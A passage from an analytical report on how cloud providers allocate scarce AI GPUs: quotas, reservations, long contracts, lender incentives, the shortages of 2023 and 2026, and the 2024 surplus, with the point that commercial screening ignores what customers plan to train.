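All three customers had described modest projects, and none reported a reply that raised a concern about their plans. The replies were about the account's history, the type of subscription, or which department should handle the request. These facts help a provider estimate credit risk, roughly the chance that a customer will not pay multiplied by the amount it could owe. They also help it estimate commercial value, or how much the customer is likely to spend in the years ahead.

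How dangerous a customer is depends on how likely they are to cause serious harm and how bad that harm would be. Much of the harm would fall on people who have no dealings with the provider and don't appear in its accounts. A laboratory that has paid its invoices for ten years would be a low credit risk and a valuable customer even if it planned to train a model that could help design a pathogen. A student with an empty account who wants one T4 GPU is a poor commercial prospect but poses almost no threat.

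Microsoft's comparison of a quota to a credit-card limit also applies to the quota review. When a bank sets a card limit, it judges whether the cardholder will repay, and it can do this well without knowing what the cardholder will buy.

The two kinds of risk sometimes overlap. Someone who pays with a stolen card is a bad credit risk and may also be planning other crimes, and a past penalty for abuse could be a warning sign of both risks. So a provider that checks for fraud will also turn away some malicious customers.

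But as an account ages, the credit risk can also fall while the risk of harm rises. Each bill a customer pays makes it a better credit risk and strengthens its case for more GPUs. If the customer means harm, the extra GPUs make it more dangerous, and the provider can't detect that intent from its payment record.

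## How do reservations and contracts decide who gets the chips?

A customer that persuades a reviewer to raise its quota may still be unable to get the GPUs, because a provider can approve far more than it owns. Suppose a region has 5,000 H100s and the provider has given 50 customers a quota of 1,000 each. Their quotas total 50,000, but the first five customers to use theirs in full would take every H100 in the region.

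An idle machine may still be unavailable to a customer. Desai explains that a Crusoe node counts as capacity for a customer only if it is working, in the right region and open to that customer's type of rental, on-demand or reserved. To be sure of getting 1,000 GPUs on a given date, our newcomer needs a booking or a contract, and the terms range from a few days paid by card to several years backed by bank loans.

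### Booking a cluster at AWS

AWS sells Capacity Blocks for machine-learning jobs that last days or weeks. The customer enters the type and number of machines, the length of the booking and a range of dates, and AWS returns the cheapest offer that fits. The price moves with supply and demand until the customer buys, then stays fixed. AWS bills the full amount up front, within 12 hours, and allows no cancellations.

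Customers can buy a Capacity Block without a salesperson's approval, but those with new accounts may first have to ask AWS to raise their limit from zero.

When AWS (2023) introduced EC2 Capacity Blocks, a customer could book up to 64 machines, or 512 H100s, for at most 14 days, and only in Ohio. A block can now last from one to 14 days, or any whole number of weeks up to 182 days, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. In June, AWS (2026) announced the service for B200 and B300 machines in its regions for US government work, with the same limits of 64 machines and six months.

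The often-quoted limit of 512 GPUs for about six months still applies to a single block, but a customer can hold several blocks. An organisation can hold up to 256 machines on any one date, or 2,048 GPUs, which is four times the older figure. AWS warns that it does not offer 64-machine blocks for every machine type in every region, so some customers will reach a lower limit.

Four blocks of 512 GPUs may also be less useful than one cluster of 2,048. AWS places the machines within a block close together on a fast network, but it does not promise the same for machines in different blocks. Customers cannot fix this with placement groups, because Capacity Blocks do not support them.

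AWS also takes bookings only from about 30 minutes to eight weeks before a block starts, and it begins shutting machines down half an hour before the block ends. A customer that needs a year of computing cannot secure the second half when it buys the first. It has to extend the block or book another one later, at the price and in the quantity AWS offers then.

The price of a booking is the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours and the hourly rate. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, 1,000 GPUs would cost our newcomer about $1 million for 14 days and $13.1 million for 182 days, paid in full upfront. Few new companies have that much cash to spend on one purchase. For one that does, a booking is probably the easiest route to a large cluster, because paying in advance makes the account's short history matter less.

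### Reservations at Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud's closest equivalent is a 90-day online calendar, which customers use by submitting a request that Google must approve. Google Cloud's *About future reservation requests in calendar mode* lists pre-training among the intended uses. *Create a future reservation request in calendar mode* advises customers to check which machines will be free and request those, because Google is then more likely to approve. The advice doesn't mention how customers plan to use the machines.

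The calendar also covers tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google designs. As of August 2026, Google Cloud allows up to 1,024 TPU chips per request, according to *Request a future reservation for up to 90 days (in calendar mode)*. Customers can see availability up to 120 days ahead, twice as far ahead as AWS accepts bookings, but they cannot change a request after submitting it.

Google's ordinary future reservations have no 90-day limit. The customer submits a request, which Google Cloud said in 2025 typically took five days to review. If Google approves the request, it creates the reservation on the agreed date. For GPUs, the customer also deals with a salesperson on the account team.

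Customers can reserve capacity on Azure without advance notice or a salesperson, but they must already have quota, and Microsoft offers reservations only for certain families of machines. Microsoft separately announced a preview, or trial before full release, that extended reservations to some GPU machines. Billing starts as soon as the customer makes a reservation, even if they have not started a machine. In return, the customer gets priority over those without reservations when starting machines, which matters most when a type is in short supply.

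Microsoft backs these reservations with a service guarantee, but it compensates customers with money when it fails to meet it. In its worked example, a customer who waits a total of 55 minutes in a month for one reserved machine receives a 10 per cent credit for that machine. That may satisfy a company running a website, but if a training run needs all 125 of its machines, a small credit for the missing one covers little of the cost.

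Location is a bigger problem for training. The August 2026 edition of Microsoft's *On-demand capacity reservation* for its Chinese cloud says that reservations do not support proximity placement groups, which Azure uses to keep machines close together. If the same restriction applies worldwide, a customer could reserve 125 GPU machines without any assurance that they would work well as a cluster.

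For GPUs, Microsoft recommends reserving a base of machines and using Azure Compute Fleet to find more when demand rises. Fleet searches other machine types and regions for free capacity. It cannot help if none has free capacity, and machines it finds in another region cannot join the cluster.

| Booking | Largest size | Length | Notice | Payment | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Capacity Blocks | 512 GPUs per block, 2,048 per organisation | 1 to 182 days | 30 minutes to 8 weeks | All up front | Self-service, within the account's limit |
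| Google Cloud calendar | 640 GPUs | Up to 90 days | Depends on the dates shown as available | For the period booked | Google reviews the request |
| Google Cloud future reservation | By agreement | By agreement | About five days for review | For the whole period, used or not | Google reviews the request; account team for GPUs beyond 90 days |
| Azure capacity reservation | Customer's quota and Microsoft's stock | No fixed term | None | Running-machine price from the start | Self-service, within the customer's quota |

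### What a long contract commits the customer to

None of these bookings suits a company that wants thousands of GPUs for years. Such a company signs a take-or-pay contract, under which it pays for an agreed amount of capacity even if some or all of it goes unused. CoreWeave, which is publicly traded and so has to describe its business to investors, sells most of its computing power this way.

According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, its committed contracts last about five years on average, up from four a year earlier. A contract may start on a fixed date or when CoreWeave delivers the machines, so a customer can sign for a cluster that does not exist yet. CoreWeave also rents GPUs by the hour, but it says customers generally get access through multi-year contracts.

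If our newcomer took 1,000 GPUs for five years at the same illustrative $3 an hour, it would owe about $131 million, ten times the cost of the longest Capacity Block. Unlike the AWS customer, it could pay over time, but it would have to convince CoreWeave that it could keep paying for five years, even if its product failed or a newer chip made the old ones poor value. It might resell some of the capacity it did not need, but it would still owe CoreWeave the money.

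At the end of 2025, customers had contracted for $60.7 billion of services that CoreWeave had yet to deliver, almost 12 times its revenue of $5.1 billion for the year. CoreWeave also reports a broader figure, the revenue backlog, which adds other amounts it expects to earn under committed contracts. This total was $66.8 billion at the end of 2025. *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the backlog had reached $104 billion by August 2026 and that Intrator described near-term capacity as "effectively sold out".

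A few customers account for much of this business. Microsoft provided 62 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024 and one unnamed customer another 15 per cent, according to the company's stock-market filing (Fortune, 2025). Three of CoreWeave's five largest contract customers had signed for more capacity within a year of their first purchase, adding nearly $8 billion. Microsoft's share of revenue rose to 67 per cent in 2025, according to the company's accounts.

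CoreWeave's backlog is now less concentrated. At the start of 2025 one customer accounted for 85 per cent of it, and by the end of the year none accounted for more than 35 per cent. That will spread CoreWeave's future revenue among more customers, but each of them has already claimed a share of the machines, and a newcomer gains nothing from the change if together they have booked all of them.

CoreWeave's purchasing policy also leaves few chips for customers who arrive without a contract. The company generally orders only the equipment it needs to meet its customers' requirements, and its letter to shareholders describes an instinct to "never outrun our contracts". It commits to some power supplies and building sites before it has customers for them, but it often buys chips only after signing a contract.

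### Why lenders care who the customer is

CoreWeave buys its equipment mainly with debt secured on particular assets and backed by take-or-pay contracts. Suppose it borrows $40 million to buy a 1,000-GPU cluster for one customer. CoreWeave can repay the loan from five years of the customer's fees, but if the customer goes bankrupt after one year, the lender has to rely on a year-old cluster and on CoreWeave's ability to rent it to someone else.

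The cluster is weak security for the loan because AI companies are most likely to fail when demand for their products falls, and GPU rental prices are likely to be low then too. New generations of chips reduce the value of the old ones in any case. A careful lender will therefore look closely at the customer who signed the contract. A promise from Microsoft to pay for five years is worth more to the lender than the same promise from a start-up with enough cash for nine months.

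Lenders can influence access without refusing any customer. If a financially weak customer's contract can support only a small or expensive loan, CoreWeave has to put in more of its own money, charge a higher price or sell the capacity to someone else. In 2025 the company raised about $18 billion in debt and equity and cut its average borrowing cost by more than three percentage points, which it estimates saves roughly $700 million a year. Savings of that size give it a strong incentive to sign customers whom lenders trust.

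In practice, this means customers need good credit to get access to the largest clusters, though their finances need not be as strong as Microsoft's. According to MarketBeat (2026), Intrator told investors that CoreWeave added about twice as many new reserved customers in the fourth quarter of 2025 as in any earlier quarter. He named Cursor, Midjourney and Runway, AI companies much smaller than Microsoft. The number of customers committed to spending at least $1 million also grew by nearly 150 per cent over the year.

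Intrator had an obvious reason to stress variety to investors worried about reliance on a few large customers. His examples are still good evidence that younger companies can get contracts, but they are all established businesses with known products. At $3 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys only about two weeks of our newcomer's cluster. A company with no product and no backers would find it much harder to sign for five years.

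Before financing a $131 million contract, a lender or provider will want to know who the customer is, who owns it and where its money comes from. A safety screen would cover the same information, which is far more than AWS needs to know about someone with a valid card. But a dangerous project with a rich backer could still pass these checks.

### Nvidia's place in the queue

Cloud companies have to wait for chips as well. CoreWeave uses only Nvidia GPUs because its customers' contracts specify them, so it cannot switch to another maker when Nvidia runs short. It buys components through individual purchase orders and has no long-term agreement that guarantees supply. It warns investors that a supplier's "competing commercial priorities" could delay deliveries.

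When a new generation of chips is scarce, Nvidia's choice of which orders to fill first affects which clouds can offer it. If its cloud provider is late in the queue, a start-up with an approved quota and the money to pay may still have to wait months or move to a provider that received the chips earlier.

CoreWeave has benefited from this arrangement. It says it is consistently among the first to offer Nvidia's newest systems, including the GB200 and GB300, and expects the same for the next platform, Rubin. Nvidia is also a CoreWeave customer and investor, as Fortune noted, so it benefits when CoreWeave grows.

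Those facts are consistent with a policy of favouring CoreWeave but do not prove that Nvidia has one. CoreWeave credits its own engineering, and some of its data centres have the liquid cooling and dense power supply that the newest systems need. Nvidia might send chips there first simply because CoreWeave can switch them on sooner. Whatever the reason, a company looking for new chips has to consider its provider's relationship with Nvidia as well as its own with the provider.

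### When the cloud company is also an investor

The largest cloud companies have also invested billions in AI developers, which then spend much of the money renting computers from them. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered five companies to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff reported their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

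Using public reports, the staff put the investments at $13.75 billion by Microsoft, $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google. In return, Anthropic had agreed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google, which was more than Google had invested. The staff call this pattern "circular spending". It gives the developer an investor that can supply both money and machines, which few start-ups have.

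A cloud company that invests in a partner can worry less about default than an outside lender can. One such company reasoned in an internal document that if its partner could not raise enough money, it could resell the computing infrastructure or use it itself. A hyperscaler with its own AI products can use the chips immediately, while a bank that seizes them has to find a buyer.

Partners also received discounts on computing power, some much larger than certain discounts the cloud companies advertised. The staff did not collect data on private discounts for other customers, so they could not tell how unusual the partners' terms were. Microsoft also built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use, which it described in 2020 as one of the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers in the world.

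The strongest evidence about access comes from the companies' own documents. One cloud provider complained internally that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" with steep discounts, and that this led to hoarding. A customer that gets GPUs cheaply and fears a shortage may keep them even when it doesn't immediately need them, because getting them back later could be difficult.

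In 2023 another internal document described a growing number of start-ups that the provider could not serve. These start-ups needed GPUs in short bursts to train or fine-tune models but "can't commit to long term deals". The staff also cite press reports from late 2023 of months-long waits for AI chips at the major clouds. One developer told reporters that access was impossible without an existing contract or prepayment.

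These passages show that large customers and long commitments crowded out smaller customers, at least for a time, but not that the investments caused the shortage. Microsoft and Amazon both said publicly in 2024 that they had less AI capacity than they needed, and start-ups would have struggled to get GPUs even if neither company had owned a share of an AI developer. The staff claim only that the partnerships might give a cloud company a reason to limit access for its partner's rivals.

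The staff also raise the opposite possibility. If a contract ties a large developer to one cloud, competing clouds lose a customer whose commitments could have paid for their expansion. Smaller developers would then have fewer clouds to rent from. A neocloud that borrows against its contracts could also lose its loan if it lost such a customer.

The study covers only three partnerships and the documents of five companies up to September 2024, and the published version leaves out many details to protect business secrets. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and said it was unclear whether the provider that had turned start-ups away in 2023 could serve them by 2025. Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, partly dissented (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

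The partnerships also gave the cloud companies information that no quota form would provide. At least one could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue. Another wrote that its partnership offered a "crystal ball" into AI infrastructure needs several years ahead. A cloud company in that position could learn about a very large training run well before it began. The FTC staff describe only commercial uses of this information, such as deciding where to build data centres and developing competing models.

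## Who was shut out in the shortages of 2023 and 2026?

Customers without a reservation or long contract can rent whatever machines a provider has to spare. In 2023, and again from late 2025, providers had very few to spare. They had to choose among customers who were all willing to pay, and their choices are better evidence of who gets GPUs than their published rules.

### The first shortage

In early 2023 even the providers' own staff ran short of servers. Microsoft was about to add GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to its Office programs, but three employees told the technology news site The Information that the company lacked the servers to run it and was rationing those it had among internal teams building other AI tools. At least one customer also reported a long wait for the OpenAI software that Microsoft sold through Azure. That year Microsoft agreed to rent servers from Oracle,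 a direct rival, for the AI version of its Bing search engine. Freedom Bunker's *Microsoft Pulls The Plug On Oracle AI Rental* (2026) describes the deal as an early sign of how scarce computing power had become.

Providers served their own teams and favoured partners such as OpenAI before most outside customers, which helps explain the months-long waits that the FTC staff noted. Some start-ups avoided the wait through their investors. The venture-capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Index Ventures assembled pools of GPUs for companies they had backed, according to *算力 “阶级森严”?* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn.

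ITPro's *Microsoft’s latest AI move will see it open up Azure AI Infrastructure* reports that Microsoft also gave start-ups backed by Y Combinator, which funds and coaches young companies, access to Azure's AI training infrastructure before other start-ups, in a "private preview to a limited cohort". Fast.ai students had benefited from a similar affiliation on a smaller scale when they got GPU quota from AWS by naming their course.

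### How the chips ran out again

By 2025 providers had plenty of stock and were competing on price. H100 rents then rose, although most observers had expected them to keep falling as the newer Blackwell chips, which do the same work more cheaply, arrived. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the rate for an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of almost 40 per cent.

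SemiAnalysis bases this rate on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers, sellers and providers, which it checks against completed deals. The firm also sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it has a financial interest in an active market. But its index covers the contracts under which customers rent most GPUs, while many other indexes rely on advertised prices that customers may not pay.

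Much of the new demand came from AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing software with little supervision. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026, in an article that also appeared as Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, that use of OpenAI's models through its service for businesses and developers had risen from six billion tokens a minute in October to 15 billion in late March. (A token is a fragment of text, and the count is a rough measure of how much computing a model does.)

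Supply could not keep up with demand. Memory chips became so expensive that server makers raised their prices, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters, according to SemiAnalysis. J.J. Kardwell, chief executive of the cloud company Vultr, told the Journal that other buyers had already claimed all the electricity available through 2026.

By March it was hard to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Customers with on-demand machines would not give them up, even at higher prices, and some renters sublet parts of their clusters. On AWS, customers competed to pay $14 an hour for a B200 on spot terms, which are usually cheaper than on-demand.

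The largest AI developers were short of chips too. OpenAI closed its video app Sora partly to free computing power for other products, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she spent much of her time looking for last-minute capacity. Anthropic limited customers' usage at peak hours. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* adds that GitHub set new limits on Copilot, its coding assistant, in April. But these companies already had large clusters under contract, so for them the shortage meant dropping a product or limiting some users.

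Big AI developers also made the shortage worse for everyone else. They usually rent on contracts of four or five years, while smaller companies take one to three. SemiAnalysis found that the big developers were renewing their old H100 and H200 clusters, which would otherwise have gone back on the market, and were signing shorter contracts as well.

### Microsoft's reported rules

In April 2026 Aaron Holmes, Anissa Gardizy and Stephanie Palazzolo reported in The Information that Microsoft and other cloud providers were diverting GPUs to their own teams and bigger customers. Smaller firms had to compete for the remaining servers at higher prices. Founders and investors said the shortage was affecting even well-funded start-ups backed by firms such as Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund.

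Wallstreetcn gives the fullest summary of that report. A Microsoft insider said the company prioritizes customers by how much they spend on Azure. About 1,000 of the biggest spenders get GPUs first. Next are customers who spend less but still have their own Microsoft sales representative. Smaller businesses, which deal with a reseller such as CDW instead of Microsoft, come last. A retailer that spends heavily on ordinary web servers could therefore rank above a start-up that does only AI.

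Microsoft had also begun to require anyone who wanted Blackwell chips to rent at least 1,000 of them for at least a year. At the illustrative $3 per chip-hour used earlier, that minimum would cost about $26 million, which fits the reported contract values of tens of millions of dollars. Customers who would accept older Nvidia chips faced waits of weeks to months. Azure told its staff that customers should expect long waits until at least the end of 2026.

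Unlike a quota, a minimum order excludes customers who want too few GPUs rather than too many. The university laboratory that wants 64 GPUs to study crop disease could not rent Blackwell chips from Microsoft on these terms. Our newcomer, which wants 1,000, would just qualify if it could pay for a full year. If its training run took only two months, it would have to find another use for the chips or pay for ten months it did not need.

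Microsoft also applied a "use it or lose it" rule to pay-as-you-go GPU customers and to start-ups that had received free credits from the company. It tracked how busy the GPUs were and could withdraw access if they sat idle for even a few hours. A researcher who runs an experiment in the morning and studies the results all afternoon might break this rule, while a training run that keeps every GPU working day and night would not.

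The evidence for these rules comes from press reports, mainly a single one. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, published matching details on the same day as Wallstreetcn, but it appears to have drawn on the same original report, so it adds little independent support. Neither account includes a response from Microsoft.

An earlier report makes the general picture more believable. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in October that Azure was already short of capacity in some regions and that Microsoft could make exceptions for key customers who wanted more. People familiar with the matter also said that Microsoft had told some employees to close internal projects in those regions, so its own teams did not always come first. In August 2026, Microsoft was still saying that demand for Azure exceeded its capacity, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure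 Growth* (2026).

### Harder terms at the neoclouds

A start-up that Microsoft turned away could try a neocloud, but it would have to compete with Microsoft for capacity there. Microsoft had committed more than $80 billion to renting capacity from neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Nscale and Nebius, according to Freedom Bunker.

CoreWeave also became harder for small customers to use. Towards the end of 2025 it raised its prices by more than 20 per cent and began asking smaller customers to sign for at least three years instead of one, according to the Journal's article in the Hindustan Times. At $3 an hour, 1,000 GPUs for one year cost about $26 million. At $3.60 for three years they cost about $95 million, so the minimum commitment became 3.6 times as large, mostly because of the longer term.

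Other neoclouds made similar demands. SemiAnalysis reports that some of the largest stopped renting single nodes, and that customers were agreeing to prepay more than 20 per cent on contracts of four years or longer, which had been unusual. Providers could also choose start and end dates that suited their stock. A year earlier they had been cutting prices to fill their machines.

Krea, a start-up that makes image-generation software, found it harder to rent chips after late 2025, despite having raised $83 million from investors including Andreessen Horowitz. In late 2025 it rented several hundred Blackwell chips for six months at $2.80 an hour each. When it sought more to train new models from scratch, some salespeople stopped answering its calls, others said they had no stock, and some would not negotiate unless Krea agreed to a three-year contract. Krea eventually signed for one year at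 $3.70 an hour per chip, 32 per cent more than before.

Another founder wanted almost exactly what our newcomer wants, a tightly linked cluster of nearly 1,000 GPUs. Nvidia's salespeople said such a cluster would be extremely hard to find at the major clouds and would cost more than $70,000 a day. That is about $2.90 per GPU-hour, which is not an extreme rate, so the harder problem was finding that many linked GPUs free at once.

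Will Falcon, chief executive of the neocloud Lightning AI, said his company had about 40,000 GPUs online and requests from some 40 customers for about 400,000 more. The true shortfall was probably smaller, because customers who expect refusals have reason to ask several providers for the same GPUs. But the average request was for about 10,000 GPUs, and a provider with buyers that large waiting has little reason to spend time on a customer who wants 64.

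### Prices from spring to October 2026

Prices kept rising after the spring, but the size of the increase depends on the measure. Ornn, a company that tracks GPU rental prices and also brokers rentals, reported that the spot price of a Blackwell chip rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in the two months to early April. In April, the venture capitalist Tunguz argued that spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days, and he expected the B200 to settle above $5 an hour for the summer.

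In October, Andreessen Horowitz published a chart of Ornn's data showing how GPU rents had changed since January. Two news reports of the chart give different figures. Asianet Newsable reports that rents rose 35 per cent for the H100, 120 per cent for the B200 and 160 per cent for the H200. A Russian report, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), puts the same three increases at 54, 111 and 143 per cent, and adds a 9 per cent rise for the much older A100.

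The Russian report may have mixed up two measures. It gives 9 and 143 per cent as its smallest and largest rises since January. According to Asianet Newsable, Andreessen Horowitz also used those figures to compare rents with what they would have been if each chip had lost value steadily over six years. A mix-up cannot fully explain the discrepancy, because rents should look higher against a falling baseline than against January's prices, yet the Russian figures for the H200 and B200 are the lower of the two sets. The safest reading is that rents for the H100 rose by between a third and a half, while those for the H200 and B200 more than doubled.

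According to the Russian report, spot rents for the H100 and B200 also fell in the first quarter, to about 23 per cent below their January level. Over the same months, SemiAnalysis recorded a steep rise in rents on one-year H100 contracts. Spot and contract rents can move separately for a while, but this divergence is hard to reconcile with Tunguz's claim that spot prices lead.

Ornn's figures also come from an interested party. Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm led a $33 million investment in Ornn in June, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* (November 2026). The investor was therefore publicising the data of a company it partly owned.

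Other evidence supports this, however. *Is Compute the New Oil?*, a blog post by Westenberg, reports that AWS raised its price for Capacity Blocks from $5.19 to $5.97 per H100-hour between August and October. It also mentions higher list prices at Lambda, Runpod and Nebius. At the October price, our newcomer's 14-day booking of 1,000 GPUs would cost about $2 million, twice the earlier estimate.

In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in a neocloud index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The advertised rate came from 36 listings by 34 providers, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Part of the gap probably reflects discounts for customers who rent in bulk or for long periods. If so, a newcomer that pays the listed price pays almost 30 per cent more than customers who can negotiate.

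| Date | Chip | Kind of price | Per GPU-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100 | One-year contract | $1.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | H100 | One-year contract | $2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| February 2026 | Blackwell | Spot | $2.75 | Hindustan Times, citing Ornn |
| April 2026 | Blackwell | Spot | $4.08 | Hindustan Times, citing Ornn |
| August 2026 | H100 | AWS Capacity Block | $5.19 | Westenberg |
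| October 2026 | H100 | AWS Capacity Block | $5.97 | Westenberg |
| October 2026 | H100 | Neocloud transactions | $2.74 | EconoTimes |
| October 2026 | H100 | Median advertised rate | $3.53 | EconoTimes |

The shortage also benefited companies that already owned chips. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in an October interview that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year before. Meta owns one of the world's largest fleets of Nvidia chips. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, contrasts his remark with the position of companies that rent.

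### Pools, brokers and buying chips

Venture investors responded much as they had in 2023. Hemant Taneja, who runs General Catalyst, sent a survey on access to computing power to the founders his firm had backed. The firm then considered setting up a shared pool of GPUs or negotiating with providers on the start-ups' behalf.

A pool could help start-ups meet minimum orders. Twenty start-ups that need 50 GPUs each cannot meet Microsoft's minimum separately, but a fund could sign for all 1,000 and divide them. The fund's credit would also back the contract, which should reassure the provider and its lenders. The provider might then know very little about the companies using the machines, even if it knew the fund well.

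Start-ups could also seek capacity through brokers such as Ornn, which connects those willing to pay for short contracts with neoclouds that have capacity. By November, General Catalyst was in talks to invest in Ornn, according to Newcomer. Two investors had turned down deals in this business partly because they doubted that the shortage would last.

The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes companies that lease capacity from cloud providers and resell it to customers. (Inference means running a finished model, not training one.) These companies had grown quickly without buying any AI chips, but some began buying them when they could no longer rent enough capacity.

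Collide, which makes AI agents for the oil and gas industry, considered spending about $500,000 on Nvidia GPUs and renting space for them in a data centre. Its founder, Collin McLelland, expected this to cost more than renting GPUs at first but less over several years. At the $40,000 per GPU assumed earlier for a complete cluster, $500,000 would buy about 12 GPUs. That may be enough to run agents for a small company's customers, but not to replace a training cluster. Companies that need thousands of GPUs would have to raise far more money and also find power and building space.

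### Were most of the machines idle?

A widely repeated figure suggests that the shortage was partly artificial. Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud costs, claimed that 95 per cent of the GPU capacity that thousands of organisations had set aside for their own use was idle. According to Exame, companies had taken more than they needed because they feared losing access later. By June the figure was in the headline of an opinion article, *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (Sherman, 2026).

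Cast AI has an interest in convincing companies that they waste computing power, but some other evidence supports the claim of hoarding. SemiAnalysis found customers holding on to on-demand machines, and a cloud provider complained of hoarding in documents that FTC staff read. Microsoft's practice of withdrawing idle GPUs also suggests that customers leave some unused.

The 95 per cent figure is harder to accept for the market as a whole. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, has said that A100s the company shipped six years earlier were still running at "full utilization", according to Blockworks' *Friday charts*. A Wells Fargo analyst put the utilisation of Oracle's AI infrastructure at 97.9 per cent in November 2026. Nvidia has an interest in saying that demand is strong, however, and a cloud company may count a GPU as in use whenever a customer is paying for it, even if it is doing no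 work. Oracle could therefore count a GPU as fully used while Cast AI counted it as 95 per cent idle.

An average across organisations can also differ greatly from an average across GPUs. Suppose 1,000 companies each have eight GPUs and use them 5 per cent of the time, while one AI developer has 100,000 and uses them 80 per cent of the time. The average company's GPUs are idle 95 per cent of the time, yet about 74 per cent of all the GPUs are in use at any moment. If Cast AI's sample contains many ordinary businesses and few large AI developers, its figure could be accurate for the sample but describe only a small part of the market.

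Those idle GPUs would not have given our newcomer its cluster anyway, because they were scattered among thousands of organisations.

### Money, size and relationship

Money was necessary in 2026 but did not guarantee access. Krea had raised $83 million, and some salespeople still did not return its calls. Customers also had to commit the money for a year or more, which is difficult for a young company that does not know how many GPUs it will need in six months.

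Large customers had an advantage because they could meet minimum orders, and because a provider with few machines could rent out its machines with less effort by signing one large contract than dozens of small ones. Microsoft reportedly counted everything a customer spent on Azure when ranking customers for GPUs, so a large company could have priority before it had rented any.

Connections could partly make up for small size. A start-up with the right investor might share a pool of GPUs or get early access, and a customer with its own sales representative at Microsoft ranked above one who dealt with a reseller. The press accounts mostly cover venture-funded companies, the group most likely to have such connections. Universities and independent researchers hardly appear in them, but few could have met the reported terms for Blackwell chips at Microsoft or the three-year commitment at CoreWeave.

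None of the reported rules depended on what a customer planned to train. When Krea sought extra servers to train new models from scratch, a plan that a safety reviewer would want to know more about, the salespeople who replied wanted a higher price and a longer contract.

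## What happened when GPUs were plentiful?

In the autumn of 2024, a start-up like Krea could probably have rented a few hundred H100s for a few weeks without a long contract, at well under half the peak price of the year before. The hyperscalers still imposed quotas, but many other companies now owned or had reserved GPUs they could not fully use.

### From $8 an hour to $2

In *$2 H100s*, Cheah (2024) describes the surplus as a renter who co-founded Featherless AI, which runs openly available AI models for paying customers. By his account, H100s first rented for about $4.70 an hour after they arrived in March 2023, and founders racing to train a model before their next funding round soon paid over $8. By early 2024 several providers charged about $2.85. In August 2024 customers who bid for a few days or weeks of leftover time could pay between $1 and $2 an hour.

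Cheah knew the market firsthand, but his company also benefits when rents fall. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) cites a rental index from the data company Silicon Data that also shows prices falling, though at a higher level, from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. Silicon Data draws on around 100 sources and does not broker rentals, according to Newcomer, so it has less to gain from any particular price.

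The two accounts differ by about a dollar for late 2024, probably because Cheah's lowest prices come from auctions of small amounts of spare GPU time. A typical customer then was paying closer to $3 than $2. Ordinary rates didn't fall to $2 until 2025, and by October of that year the one-year contract rate in the SemiAnalysis survey was down to $1.70.

| Date | Per H100-hour | Kind of price | Source |
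|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, at launch | about $4.70 | Market rate | Cheah |
| 2023, peak | over $8 | Market rate | Cheah |
| Early 2024 | about $2.85 | Several providers | Cheah |
| August 2024 | $1 to $2 | Auctions, for days to weeks | Cheah |
| September 2024 | $3.06 | Silicon Data index | Crosley |
| June 2025 | $2.36 | Silicon Data index | Crosley |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |

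### Where the spare chips came from

Many of the idle GPUs were already rented. In 2023 some of the older providers, which had seen GPU rents collapse after earlier cryptocurrency booms, pressed customers to sign for three to five years at $4 or more per GPU per hour, typically with 50 to 100 per cent paid in advance. At $4 an hour, three years of 1,000 H100s would have cost our newcomer about $105 million, with at least $53 million due at the start. Start-ups signed because a long contract moved them to the front of the queue for a new cluster, and having a model early helped them raise more money.

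Many of these start-ups later found they needed far fewer GPUs. Waits for H100s peaked at six months or more, and in the meantime companies such as Meta released capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Cheah writes that fine-tuning one of these usually takes one node and at most four, while training even a fairly small model from scratch takes 16 or more. A company that had reserved 128 GPUs to build its own model might now need only eight. Some start-ups' hardware was "obsolete on arrival" because they had paid for it before changing their plans.

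The surplus also grew because delayed shipments from 2023 reached data centres and the largest AI developers began moving from rented clusters to their own. Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams worldwide wanted 16 or more H100 nodes for training at any one time, while more than 50 clusters of that size existed. These are one person's estimates, but they may explain why sellers could no longer count on finding a tenant for a whole cluster.

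Companies with unused reservations began to resell them. Most had 8 to 64 nodes (64 to 512 GPUs), and they found customers through resellers and marketplaces such as Runpod, SF Compute, Together AI, Vast.ai and gpulist.ai. The original tenant remained responsible for the contract, but the provider might know nothing about the company using the machines.

### Why idle chips lead to easier terms

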